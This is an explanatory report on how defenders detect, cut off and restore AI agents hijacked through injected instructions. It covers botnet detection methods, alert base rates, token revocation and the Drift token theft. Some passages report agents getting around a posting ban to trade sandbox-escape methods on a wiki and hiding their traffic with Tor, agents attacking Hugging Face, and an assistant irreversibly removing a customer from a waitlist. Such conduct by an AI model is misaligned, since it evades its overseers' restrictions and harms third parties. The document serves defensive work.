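Defenders have found bots and hijacked accounts mainly by looking for technical traces of malicious software, many machines or accounts doing the same thing at once, and changes in an account's usual activity. Each method works less well on a user's agent that an outsider has misled, because the agent keeps using the same software, internet connection and tokens.

Related crimes are easier to detect than agent hijacking. Security software can recognize a known malicious add-on by its files. A thief who copies a token has to use it from another machine, which the mail service may notice. Attackers who run their own agents often need large numbers of new accounts, which services may also notice.

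### Mirai's accidental fingerprint

A device opening an ordinary internet connection normally picks the first packet's sequence number at random from about 4.3 billion (2^32) possibilities. Mirai's scanner instead used the address of the device it was contacting, a side effect of scanning quickly by keeping no record of each attempt.

Antonakakis and colleagues collected about 370 billion packets over seven months. The number that should have matched this pattern by chance was

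370 billion ÷ 2^32 ≈ 86

Researchers found 116.2 billion packets with Mirai's scanning pattern. Before Mirai appeared, only three addresses had scanned with this pattern, including one belonging to Team Cymru, a security company that runs regular scans. A packet with the pattern therefore almost certainly came from Mirai.

Defenders can also find such marks in encrypted traffic. *CoCoSpot* describes a system that identifies a botnet's command channel from features such as the lengths of successive messages, without reading them. It recognized more than 88 percent of the command traffic from over 20 botnets, with a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent.

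A hijacked agent may leave neither kind of mark. Suppose the hotel's reply in the trip example contained text that led the agent to forward some of the user's mail to a stranger. The mail service would receive a valid token and the same kind of request the agent would have sent if the user had wanted the mail forwarded.

*CoCoSpot*'s approach also needs a separate command channel to examine, but the agent's harmful instructions arrived in ordinary mail. The older methods become useful again if the attacker has the agent install ordinary bot software.

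### Many machines or accounts acting alike

A burst of email from one computer may be legitimate, such as a club secretary writing to members, but if 50 computers in an office each send one after contacting the same unfamiliar server, someone should investigate.

*BotMiner* (2008), by Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, turned this idea into a detector that worked without prior knowledge of a botnet's software. It grouped computers whose connections were similar in frequency, number of packets, packet size and data rate. Separately, it grouped computers that showed similar suspicious activity, such as scanning or sending spam. It flagged computers that were alike in both respects.

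Requiring both kinds of similarity reduced false alarms. People who use the same chat program have similar traffic but don't all send spam, and downloading a program is suspicious only in some contexts. Gu and colleagues report that *BotMiner* detected both centralized and peer-to-peer botnets with very few false alarms.

The method depends on the bots behaving alike. Gu and colleagues excluded cases where an operator commands each bot individually through a different channel. That was sensible in 2008, when writing thousands of separate orders would have been very laborious. An attacker could now use an AI model to write each agent a different message and assign it a different task.

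*BotMiner* also skipped traffic to the 100 most popular websites in the United States and worldwide, since those sites were unlikely to host command servers. Agents do much of their work on such sites, and an outsider's instructions can reach them there. An analyst could remove the filter, which only saved computing time, but would then have to search through everyone's ordinary use of those sites.

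Online services can make a similar comparison between accounts. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook and Instagram used to find accounts acting together. It treated two accounts' actions as a match if they involved the same thing, such as an internet address or a followed account, and occurred within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It then calculated

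similarity = matched actions ÷ all distinct actions by the two accounts

Suppose two accounts each follow ten people during a week, and eight of those actions match. Together the accounts took 12 distinct actions, so their similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 67 percent. With only one match, their similarity would be 1 ÷ 19, or about 5 percent. SynchroTrap linked similar accounts into groups and marked a group as malicious if it grew beyond a chosen size.

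In one month, the detection system SynchroTrap found more than 2 million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. One group of 450 accounts uploaded pictures promoting diet pills from a small set of internet addresses. Security specialists checked a sample of the accounts SynchroTrap found and judged that over 99 percent were malicious. Their check doesn't show how many malicious accounts the system missed.

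### Fleets that legitimately act alike

SynchroTrap worked because real users do different things at different times. That is less reliably true of agents. When a snowstorm closes an airport, thousands of agents may search the same airline's site within minutes and write to hotels in nearly the same words. If one company hosts them all, the requests may also come from the same few internet addresses. A detector that looks for synchronized behavior could flag this as a large attack.

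The detector's operator could raise the threshold so that only much larger or more similar groups cause an alert. But then a hijacking of a few hundred agents would be easier to miss.

Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers' accounts act alike partly because attackers have limited resources and have to deliver results by a deadline. Hijacking agents eases the first constraint, since each agent already has its own computer, account and internet connection. But attackers still have to deliver results on time. A thief has to send stolen money or documents somewhere, and someone promoting a product has to get the agents to mention it.

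Services should pay more attention to the destinations of agents' actions than to whether agents act at the same time. It is normal for many agents to write to a major airline after a storm. It is worth checking when agents with unrelated users all start sending documents to an address none of them had used before, though the explanation may be innocent, such as a new tax service. An attacker can make the pattern harder to spot by spreading the thefts across many destinations, but setting up and managing them takes work.

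### Changes in an account's habits

COMPA, a system that Egele, Stringhini and colleagues presented in 2013, modeled the habits of individual social media accounts, including the hours when an account posted, the app and language it used, and the people and websites it mentioned. It compared each new message with that history. Because people also change their habits for innocent reasons, COMPA looked for groups of similar messages and raised an alarm only when many of the accounts that sent them had departed from their usual behavior.

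When criminals exploited Google accounts by hand, the number of recipients was a much better warning sign than the number of messages. The criminals sent only modestly more messages than the owners had, but to far more people.

Handing an account to an agent can change most of these habits in one afternoon. The agent may send mail at 3 a.m., write in a different style, reply within seconds and contact hotels the user has never heard of. A detector trained on the user's earlier behavior would probably raise an alarm, and the user would tell it to accept the change.

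An agent broadens the range of activity that looks normal for its user's account. If a person rarely wrote to strangers but their agent does so every day, that agent, once hijacked, can do more before anything looks unusual. If the agent also imitates the user's writing from past mail, a harmful message would match the user's style.

Model updates can also resemble hijackings. When an agent maker switches a fleet to a new model overnight, thousands of accounts may change their wording and timing together. A system like COMPA looks for this combination of changed habits and similar messages.

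When an agent uses its own token, a mail service can avoid some of the confusion by keeping separate histories for the agent and the user. An agent that only manages a calendar should behave fairly consistently, so a sudden request for bank statements would stand out. Unusual requests are harder to spot when the agent signs in through the browser, because the service may record its actions and the user's as a single history. They are also harder to spot with a general-purpose agent, whose user might reasonably ask for something new every day.

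### Why most alerts could be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when hijackings are rare. Suppose a company checks one million agents, of which 1,000 are hijacked, and its detector catches 99 percent of the hijacked agents and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. The detector would flag 990 hijacked agents and 4,995 that were not hijacked.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
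|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Not hijacked | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,985 | 994,015 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 5,985 alerts, or about 17 percent, are correct. In general,

share of alerts that are correct = dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

where *h* is the share of agents that are hijacked, *d* is the share of hijacked agents that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other agents that it wrongly flags. Changing one number at a time shows which matter most:

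| Change to the example | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The detector catches every hijacked agent | 17% |
| The false alarm rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 agents are hijacked instead of 1,000 | 67% |
| 10 agents are hijacked instead of 1,000 | 0.2% |

Catching the last ten hijacked agents barely changes the result, because nearly all the work of investigating alerts comes from false alarms. The detector is also least useful early in an outbreak, when only a few agents are hijacked and a warning would help most.

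*CoCoSpot*'s false alarm rate of under 0.1 percent applies to individual connections, so a computer that makes 10,000 connections a day could cause up to ten false alarms daily. False alarms also accumulate when a company repeats a check on its agents. If each daily check has an independent 0.5 percent chance of wrongly flagging an agent, about 14 percent of agents that haven't been hijacked would be flagged at least once in 30 days (1 − 0.995^30).

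A second, independent check can make alerts much more reliable. Suppose it confirms 90 percent of the true alerts and only 5 percent of the false ones. That leaves 891 true alerts and about 250 false ones, so 78 percent of the remaining alerts are correct. *BotMiner* gained accuracy in a similar way by requiring both suspicious traffic and suspicious activity. The gain would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes, as two AI models reading the same email might.

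Operators can also plant decoys. For example, they could put a fake password in a mailbox and set an alarm on the account it opens. No legitimate task would require that password, so anyone who tried it would almost certainly be an intruder or a misled agent, and false alarms should be rare. But the decoy would not detect a hijacked agent that only sent misleading messages.

The acceptable number of false alerts depends on how the system responds to each one. Asking a user to confirm a payment takes a few seconds, while suspending the agent could ruin a trip. Human review also intrudes on privacy. In the example, employees checking every alert would look into the affairs of 4,995 people whose agents had done nothing wrong.

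### What each party can see

The evidence of a hijacking is usually divided among several parties.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text the agent sends to the model, including outsiders' messages, and the model's requests to use tools | What finally happened in the user's accounts |
| Agent maker that hosts the agent | Tool requests and their results, stored notes, add-ons and settings | What the user really wanted, beyond the instructions given |
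| Agent maker whose software runs on users' machines | Possibly nothing, unless users choose to send reports | Most of what the agent reads and does |
| Online service | Actions in its own accounts, the token or session behind them, and similar actions in other accounts | What the agent read elsewhere, and why it acted |
| User | What they asked for, plus sent messages and charges if they check | The full text the model received, and what happened to other users |

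In the hotel example, the model provider has the best chance of seeing the harmful text, because that text had to pass through the model. The mail service might notice that hundreds of other accounts had forwarded mail to the same stranger. Only the user knows for certain that they never wanted any mail forwarded.

One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent software for dots, so it can connect the text an agent read with what the agent did next. With OpenClaw, that evidence is usually split between the user's machine and the company that hosts the model. If the user also runs the model at home, outsiders may never see the harmful text.

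Companies that use agents at work can collect more detailed records. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud service, one log can include an agent's ID, standing instructions, safeguards and the number of copies made from the same template. An investigator could use such a log to check whether somebody had changed an agent's instructions and how many copies were affected.

Some logs omit important details, however. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agent Discovery Limitations* warns that Amazon's records of calls to AI models don't include the agent's version, so Palo Alto's monitoring product can wrongly show one version's activity under the others. An investigator might then think a repaired agent was still misbehaving.

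### Signed requests

Websites have traditionally recognized automated visitors by a name the software sends with each request, but anyone can send a false one. Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development through the Internet Engineering Task Force since 2025, replaces the name with a digital signature. The agent maker publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which its agents use to sign their requests. The website checks each signature with the public key. Signatures expire quickly, so someone who copies one can't use it for long.

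Signing requests lets a website reliably identify the company or product behind them. It would be harder for an attacker's own agent to pose as a well-known one, and administrators would know whom to contact about a problem. But a hijacked agent would sign its requests as usual, so a harmful request could carry a genuine signature, just as a harmful email can pass the checks on its sender.

How much privacy users lose depends on what the signature identifies. If every agent from one maker uses the same key, a website learns only which product is visiting, which protects users but doesn't help the website pick out one hijacked agent among a million. If each agent has its own permanent identifier, websites could compare records and track one person's agent across sites, much as advertisers have tracked people with cookies.

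A reasonable compromise is to give each agent a different identifier at every website. The website can then recognize a returning agent or report it to the maker, and only the maker can connect the identifiers to a user. The maker would still hold a sensitive list of users and their agents' identifiers, which could be demanded by police or stolen.

Signatures could also harm competition. If websites block everything without a recognized signature, people who build their own agents may lose access even though they have done nothing wrong. This would be less likely if websites used signatures to give trusted agents extra access and left basic browsing open to everyone.

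### Shared records

Each party sees only part of a hijacking, but several might detect it by sharing what they see. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives companies a common format for telling each other about security events, such as the end of a login session or the possible theft of a password. An agent maker could use this format to warn a mail service that an agent may have been hijacked.

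Even a short warning from one service to another reveals that a person uses both and may have a security problem. If ten services automatically acted on one company's false alarm, the user could lose access to ten accounts at once.

If AI companies shared full logs, investigators could trace a harmful message from one mailbox through an agent to the next victim. But an agent's logs can contain medical letters, family arguments and confidential work, including messages from people who never agreed to any AI company's terms. Combining logs from several companies would also create an attractive target for thieves.

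Companies could share narrower information instead. A mail service that finds a harmful message could compute a hash, a short code calculated from the message's text, and ask agent makers how many of their agents have read a message with the same hash. Each maker could answer by searching its own records. This reveals far less, but changing one letter of the message changes the hash, and an attacker with an AI model can easily write a different version for each victim. Matching by meaning would catch more versions but also cause more false alarms.

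For most purposes, companies could sensibly keep detailed logs for a limited time and share only specific warnings. Investigators could request more when they had evidence of a serious attack. But logs that companies delete after a few days would be little help with a harmful memory that an agent acts on months later.

### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

Outsiders have traced one large group of agents from what it left on public websites. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had given them timed web-research tasks. Nobody had hijacked them, and they weren't working in users' accounts. They were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way to post on DSEwiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

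*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts on a wiki where agents exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions. The first successful post was on May 24, and activity jumped on June 16. Internet addresses connected with OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July.

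The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They attributed the posts to OpenAI partly because the agents described themselves as OpenAI's, which was weak evidence by itself because anyone can write that in a post. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the attribution remained an educated guess until OpenAI confirmed it.

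The administrator of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over was already deleting their pages by June 19. OpenAI probably knew about the takeover by late June, judging by the visits and the sudden stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, which is true of the public at most. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting similar ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

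Once the posts were public, other people quickly found more. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours he was sharing new sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that a public page of visitor statistics at Vanderbilt University showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news address, and that these requests contained the agents' search queries.

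The names and phrases were a much less reliable fingerprint than Mirai's. Outsiders had not independently confirmed many of the later finds and could not connect most of the new sites to a particular company. Someone could also copy the phrases as a joke or to mislead investigators.

Outsiders would find it harder to trace hijacked personal agents in this way. OpenAI's agents wrote in public, reused their names and phrases, and often said where they came from. Agents that send harmful messages from their users' mailboxes leave most of the evidence in private accounts. The volunteers' method would be most useful against hijacked agents that post on forums or social networks.

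The case also shows that the company running the agents can see much more than outsiders can. Von Arx and colleagues had only the posts, while OpenAI could examine the agents' reasoning and the tasks it had given them. If the agents had signed their requests, the wiki's administrator might have known whom to contact in May. But these agents had already found a way around a ban on posting, and some used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so they might have avoided a signing requirement too.

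### Counting addresses, names and agents

Even a perfect fingerprint doesn't show how many bots there are. Antonakakis and colleagues found Mirai's fingerprint in scans from 55.4 million internet addresses, but estimated that the botnet peaked at about 600,000 devices, or about one for every 92 addresses.

As with Conficker, address changes inflated the count. A camera that received a new address every day would appear under about 30 addresses in a month. Devices also joined and left the botnet during the seven months, so more than 600,000 were infected in total, though nobody knows how many more.

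The researchers got a better estimate by counting the addresses scanning at the start of each hour. They included only those sending at least five packets per second and treated a scan as finished after 20 minutes of inactivity. Few devices change address in such a short time, so this mostly avoids counting one device twice. The count can still be too low, because several devices in a home may share one address.

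Attacks are also easy to overcount. The researchers recorded 64,000 attack commands, but servers often repeated a command, and sometimes several servers issued the same one. After combining matching commands sent within 90 seconds of each other, the researchers counted 15,194 attacks.

Internet addresses are even less useful for counting agents. A company can run a million agents behind a few addresses, which would make the fleet look tiny. Counting accounts can cause the opposite error, as it did on Moltbook, where the average owner had dozens of agent accounts.

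The wiki posts show how hard it is to count agents by their activity. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports 15,000 to 18,000 edits. The true number may be higher, because DSEwiki didn't save edits of 64 characters or fewer. According to Ars Technica, the posts carried 3,700 different names, but one agent could have used several names and several agents could have shared one.

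In a separate incident in July 2026, other OpenAI agents exchanged messages through an internal system, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to the research group Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of at least 58 each. At that rate, about 310 agents could have written all 18,000 posts on the wiki, but if each name belonged to a different agent, there were 3,700. The tasks were different, so neither figure is a good estimate, but outsiders could easily be wrong about the number of agents by a factor of ten.

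The number of affected websites was uncertain too. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) reported more than ten beyond the wiki, Nolan at least 12, and Axios at least 14, all within two days. Investigators were still finding sites and didn't all require the same evidence to count one.

A company that reports hijacked agents should state what it counted. If one person's agent runs five copies, each copy uses two accounts, and the same harmful memory misleads all of them on each of three days, the company could report one victim, five agents, ten compromised connections or 30 incidents. The number of people whose accounts an outsider misused is usually the most informative figure, provided the company also gives the period it covers. It should report recipients of harmful messages separately, since many of them may never have used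 an agent.

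## Cutting off and restoring a hijacked agent

Restarting a camera was enough to remove Mirai, at least for a while. Recovering from a hijacked agent takes more work, because the damage can be in several places. If the user deletes the agent without revoking its tokens, an outsider who copied them can keep reading the user's mail. If the user revokes the tokens but keeps the agent, a false entry in its memory can mislead it again once the user reconnects it.

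The steps below adapt the usual response to a stolen account.

| Step | What can happen if the user skips it |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | It keeps sending messages or spending money during the investigation. |
| 2. Revoke its tokens at every connected service | An outsider with copies keeps using the accounts after the agent is gone. |
| 3. Find out what it did | The user doesn't know which payments to dispute or whom to warn. |
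| 4. Inspect its memory and add-ons | The restored agent follows the same harmful instruction again. |
| 5. Undo what can be undone | A forwarding rule keeps sending the outsider copies of new mail. |
| 6. Warn contacts | People, or their agents, act on messages the hijacked agent sent. |
| 7. Reconnect with fewer permissions | The next hijacking can do as much damage as the last one. |

### Stopping the agent

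Pausing the agent is better at first than deleting it, because its memory and logs are evidence. The pause should cover scheduled tasks and any sub-agents the agent has started. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that agents can create sub-agents in ways their operators don't always see.

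If the agent runs on the user's own computer, an outsider may also have used the agent to install ordinary malware there. The user should then disconnect that computer and take the next steps from another device, since the malware could steal each new password as the user types it.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause trouble too. In the trip example, the agent might have cancelled one hotel without yet booking another, so the user needs to check for unfinished tasks.

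### Revoking tokens

Most large services have a settings page that lists the apps with access to an account, and the user can remove the agent there. Changing the password may not cut the agent off, because OAuth gives apps tokens to use instead of the password, and only some services cancel those tokens when the password changes.

If the agent signed in to a website through a browser, the site may not list it as an app. The user then has to choose an option such as "sign out of all devices" and change the password if an outsider could have seen it. Clearing the agent's cookies deletes only the agent's copy of the session.

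Even after the user revokes access, the service may not shut the agent out immediately. Some services check every request with the token issuer, so a revoked token stops working at once. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, which is faster but doesn't show whether the user has revoked it. In the second kind of system, cutting off all of one user's access tokens can be "extremely complicated if not technically impossible", according to *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

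The usual compromise is to cancel the refresh token and let the access token expire. NIST's draft guidelines recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour. The final figure may differ because NIST invited comments on token lifetimes before it finalized the guidelines on September 15, 2026 (NIST (2026)).

If a user cancels at a random moment, an hour-long access token has 30 minutes left on average. With several services, the outsider keeps some access until the last token expires. Suppose there are *n* tokens, each equally likely to have any amount of time left up to an hour, independently of the others. The chance that all of them have expired after a fraction *t* of an hour is t^n, and the average wait for the last one is

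n / (n + 1) hours

That is 50 minutes for five services. The criminals who exploited Google accounts by hand needed only about 20 minutes per account, so this delay leaves time for serious harm.

Shorter token lifetimes would help, but they mean more renewals. If 3 million agents each use three services, hour-long tokens require about 2,500 renewals per second across the fleet, and five-minute tokens would require 30,000. A service could reasonably use very short-lived tokens for payments and longer-lived ones for reading a calendar.

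### A timeline with four services

Suppose that at 1:55 p.m. an outsider copies everything needed to use an agent's four connections. The user notices a strange message in the sent folder and stops the agent at 2:00.

| Service | What the user does | When the outsider loses access | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Revokes access at 2:05 p.m. | 2:50 p.m. | The service accepts an access token issued at 1:50 until it expires. |
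| Calendar | Revokes access at 2:06 p.m. | 2:06 p.m. | The service asks the token issuer about every request. |
| Airline | Signs out all sessions at 3:20 p.m. | 3:20 p.m. | The agent signed in through a browser, so the airline didn't list it as an app. |
| File storage | Revokes access at 9:00 a.m. the next day | 9:40 a.m. the next day | The user had forgotten the connection, and the outsider renewed the access token at 8:40. |

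After the agent stops, the outsider can still use the mailbox for 50 minutes and the stored files for 19 hours and 40 minutes. If the outsider had renewed the mail token just before 2:05, they would have kept the mailbox until about 3:05.

Forgetting one service did far more damage here than the technical delay. An agent maker could prevent such an oversight by keeping a full list of connections and offering one button that revokes them all. If the user had pressed it at 2:05, the outsider would have lost access to the mail, calendar and files by 3:05 at the latest. The user would still have had to deal with the airline session separately.

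### Faster cancellation and tokens tied to a device

Services can shorten the delay by warning each other, for example through the Shared Signals Framework. Galluzzo and Regenscheid caution that the benefit depends on how accurate and timely the signals are, and on whether the receiving service connects them to its system for cancelling tokens. Without that connection, a hijacked agent may keep its access until someone reads the warning and cancels its tokens.

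They also recommend that companies consider two draft internet standards. With Token Status List, the issuer publishes a compact list showing which tokens are still valid, so services can check a token without asking the issuer about each request. Global Token Revocation gives companies a standard way to request the cancellation of all of one user's tokens.

The service also has to check permission each time the agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that relied on permission decisions made at startup. After an attacker broke into one of its components, those old decisions still let the attacker reach sensitive account functions.

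Tying a token to one device would make many stolen copies useless. With device-bound session credentials, an emerging method for browsers, the user's device keeps a secret key in protected hardware. The device uses that key to prove that the session hasn't moved to another machine. A thief who copies only the session cookie can't supply that proof.

Binding credentials to a key on one device is a good defense against stolen credentials but does little about a hijacked agent, which acts from the right device with the right key. It is also harder to apply to an agent that a company hosts, because the device is then one of the company's servers and the agent may move between them. The company could instead keep the key in a separate system that signs requests for the agent.

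### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, held tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where businesses keep sales and customer records. The attackers had refresh tokens as well as access tokens, according to Paganini's *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (2025), so short-lived access tokens alone would not have kept them out. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected.

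*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the dates below. The date Salesloft confirmed the breach comes from the security company Field Effect.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 8 | The first known thefts of Salesforce data begin. |
| August 9 | The attackers use tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. |
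| August 18 | The last known thefts of Salesforce data take place. |
| August 19 | Salesloft confirms the breach. |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active Drift tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removes Drift from its app marketplace. |
| August 28 | Google announces that it has revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the connection between Google Workspace and Drift. |

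The revocation itself worked well. Two companies cut off hundreds of organizations' connections at once, without waiting for each customer to act. Google also canceled the Drift Email tokens without customers having to do anything, according to the security company Astrix (2025). If 700 organizations had each needed to find the right settings page, some would probably have taken weeks, as the slowest companies did with the Conficker patch.

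But the revocation came 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so it stopped none of the known thefts, though it may have prevented others. It was also too narrow at first. Salesloft initially said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, and the Drift Email tokens may have stayed valid for up to eight more days. The only misuse of those tokens that Larsen and colleagues mention was on August 9, so it isn't clear that this delay harmed anyone.

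Customers had to do the hardest part of the recovery. The attackers searched the stolen records for other credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud and the data service Snowflake. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those credentials, so customers had to search their own records for any the attackers could have found, replace them, and check whether someone had already used them. A personal agent's mailbox presents the same problem on a smaller scale, since people email each other door codes and Wi-Fi passwords.

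The Drift case also shows that cutting off access can affect more than the compromised product. Field Effect reports that Salesforce later disabled all its connections with Salesloft's technology, so customers lost other tools too.

### Credentials that outlive the malware

A stolen credential can keep working after police dismantle the malware that stole it. On November 12, 2026, Europol announced the latest results of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware. Police in nine countries had seized 235 servers and 257 domains behind three malware kits (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). One of the kits, StealC, was designed to steal passwords and other data from infected computers for resale.

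The investigators identified credentials belonging to 6.4 million victims. Otto's headline gives 6.4 million as the number of credentials, which is a different measure because one victim can lose several passwords. The suspects had been offering the credentials for sale, so seizing the servers could not retrieve copies that buyers already had.

The authorities are sharing the data with services such as Have I Been Pwned, where people can check whether criminals have their credentials. Each victim then has to replace those credentials. Even if 90 percent did so, the stolen credentials of up to 640,000 people could still work.

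Most access tokens in such a collection would have expired before the police found them, but passwords, API keys and some refresh tokens can last for months or longer. Leftover tokens made the second wave of the Nx attack possible.

### Finding out what the agent did

The user can start by checking the sent folder, recent payments and the agent's own record of its actions, but a hijacked agent may have altered that record or deleted messages. The joint guidance advises organizations to keep agents from writing to their logs and to require a person's approval before any log entries are deleted. Records kept by the connected services are usually safer. In the Drift theft, the attackers deleted the jobs they had used to extract data, but Salesforce's logs survived.

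The investigation also needs to find out when the hijacking began. This can be difficult because, as Tran notes, some injected instructions on Moltbook were stored and took effect only later. A message that arrived in March might cause a payment in June. A user who looks only at the day of the payment may find nothing unusual and conclude that the agent made a mistake.

An agent that repairs or restores itself from last week's backup will still have a false memory entry from a month ago. The joint guidance recommends keeping earlier versions so that an organization can return an agent to known good behavior, but someone still has to decide which version was good.

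Reading the agent's memory is not always enough to find a false entry, because it may look ordinary. A note giving the accountant's new email address, for example, could be useful or could be the whole attack. It helps if the product records the source of each entry, since a note about the accountant that came from a travel website is suspicious.

Some products, such as OpenAI's dots, make this worse by not letting users delete individual memories, so removing one bad entry could mean losing every useful one.

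The user should also find and remove the message or page that misled the agent. Otherwise, a clean agent that searches the same mailbox may read the same text and be misled again, much as a camera that still had its factory password caught Mirai again after a restart.

### Undoing the damage and warning people

The first things to reverse are changes inside accounts. An intruder may have added a mail-forwarding rule, a recovery address or a payee, and these remain even after the agent is shut down and its tokens are revoked. The user can usually remove them in minutes. A bank may be able to stop a recent transfer, but a cryptocurrency payment is generally final, and the user can't undo the disclosure of emails the intruder has read.

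An agent can cause lasting harm even when nobody has hijacked it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a news report about an AI assistant that had interfered with a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. An agent maker can reduce such cases by sorting actions by how easily they can be undone and requiring approval before the irreversible ones.

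Warnings should go out as soon as the user knows who received harmful messages, even if other repairs are unfinished, because most clicks on Koobface's links came within two days.

The user should send the warning personally, preferably by phone or from another account. The warning should describe what the harmful message asked for but not quote it, since a recipient's own agent might read the quoted instruction and follow it. Recipients who have agents should also check what those agents did, because an agent that obeyed the message could already be sending it to another set of contacts.

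### Reconnecting the agent

The restored agent should get new tokens, and only for the services it needs. In the trip example, the user might let it read the calendar and draft emails, but send the emails and make any payments themselves. They could add other permissions one at a time over several weeks.

Companies can go further by giving an agent credentials for a single job. The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is done, and new ones for each high-impact action. A household is unlikely to set this up, but an agent maker could do it automatically. For example, an agent rebooking a flight would get permission to pay one airline, up to a set amount, for one afternoon.

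These limits weaken if users keep approving new requests. Tran warns that a hijacked post can steer an agent into asking for more tools, which prompts new permission requests. A user who has just spent an evening repairing an agent may be glad it is working again and click "allow".

### Who could suspend an agent

When Mirai infected a home camera, the internet provider could quarantine the customer because it knew who the customer was and carried all of the camera's traffic. No company is in quite the same position with every agent. The identity service in the table is the company whose login a person uses for other services, such as Google when a website lets users sign in with their Google account.

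| Party | What it can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The agent's calls to its models | Use of another company's model, and use of copied tokens |
| Agent maker that hosts the agent | Everything the agent does | Use of copied tokens, until the services revoke them |
| Agent maker whose software runs on users' machines | New downloads of a harmful version | Copies already running |
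| Add-on marketplace | New installations of a harmful add-on | Copies already installed, unless the agent software checks a list of banned add-ons |
| Identity service | New sign-ins at services that rely on it | Accounts with separate passwords, and sessions already open |
| Online service | The agent's access to the user's account there | The agent's activity everywhere else |

An agent maker that hosts its agents is in a position most like the internet provider's. It can pause any or all of its agents, and it knows which customer to notify. If it also holds the tokens, it can ask each service to revoke them.

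Self-hosted software such as OpenClaw may have no central off switch. If the model provider refuses the agent's calls, the user or an outsider might connect the agent to another model. If the model also runs on the user's own hardware, the online services the agent uses are the only companies that can still act, and each controls only its own accounts.

Police have deleted malware from private computers with a court's permission, but removing a harmful instruction from an agent's memory would be harder. Bots in the same botnet run much the same malicious file, which has no legitimate use. An agent's harmful instruction might be a single sentence among the user's own notes, worded differently on every machine, so an officer would have to read private notes to find it.

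The makers of self-hosted software could build in a remote off switch. This would help in an outbreak. But many people run their own agents because they don't want a company to have that control, and developers could remove the switch from open-source software. A more acceptable measure would be a public list of harmful add-ons and vulnerable versions. The software could check the list automatically and block anything on it unless the user overrides the warning.

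### Quarantine and its costs

Some customers quarantined because of Mirai complained that they couldn't work. People who rely on an agent could lose more than that if a company restricted it. For example, a blind user may have an agent read and answer mail, and a shop owner may have one take orders overnight.

Many suspensions would also be mistakes. In the earlier example of a detector checking a million agents, 990 of its 5,985 alerts were correct. Let *H* be the average harm that suspending a hijacked agent prevents, and *C* the average cost to each user who loses an agent. Suspending every flagged agent is worthwhile only if

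990 × H > 5,985 × C

so *H* has to be at least about six times *C*. Holding a payment for an hour costs an innocent user little, so it easily passes this test when the alternative might be an empty bank account. Shutting off an entire agent for a week often would not.

This is a good reason to restrict agents in stages. A company could first hold payments and messages to new recipients and ask the user about them. It could suspend the whole agent if the user confirms that something is wrong or if the evidence is strong. The joint guidance likewise recommends that agents keep some functions when others fail.

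A partly quarantined agent that can still read mail and visit websites may be able to leak information through the addresses it visits, even if it can't send messages. The quarantine should therefore also block open-ended web access, and perhaps limit the agent to showing the user their calendar and new mail.

Central control also gives a few companies a great deal of power. A company that can pause a million agents could do so by mistake, under pressure from a government, or to keep users from dealing with a competitor. An intruder who gained this control could turn off everyone's agents at once.

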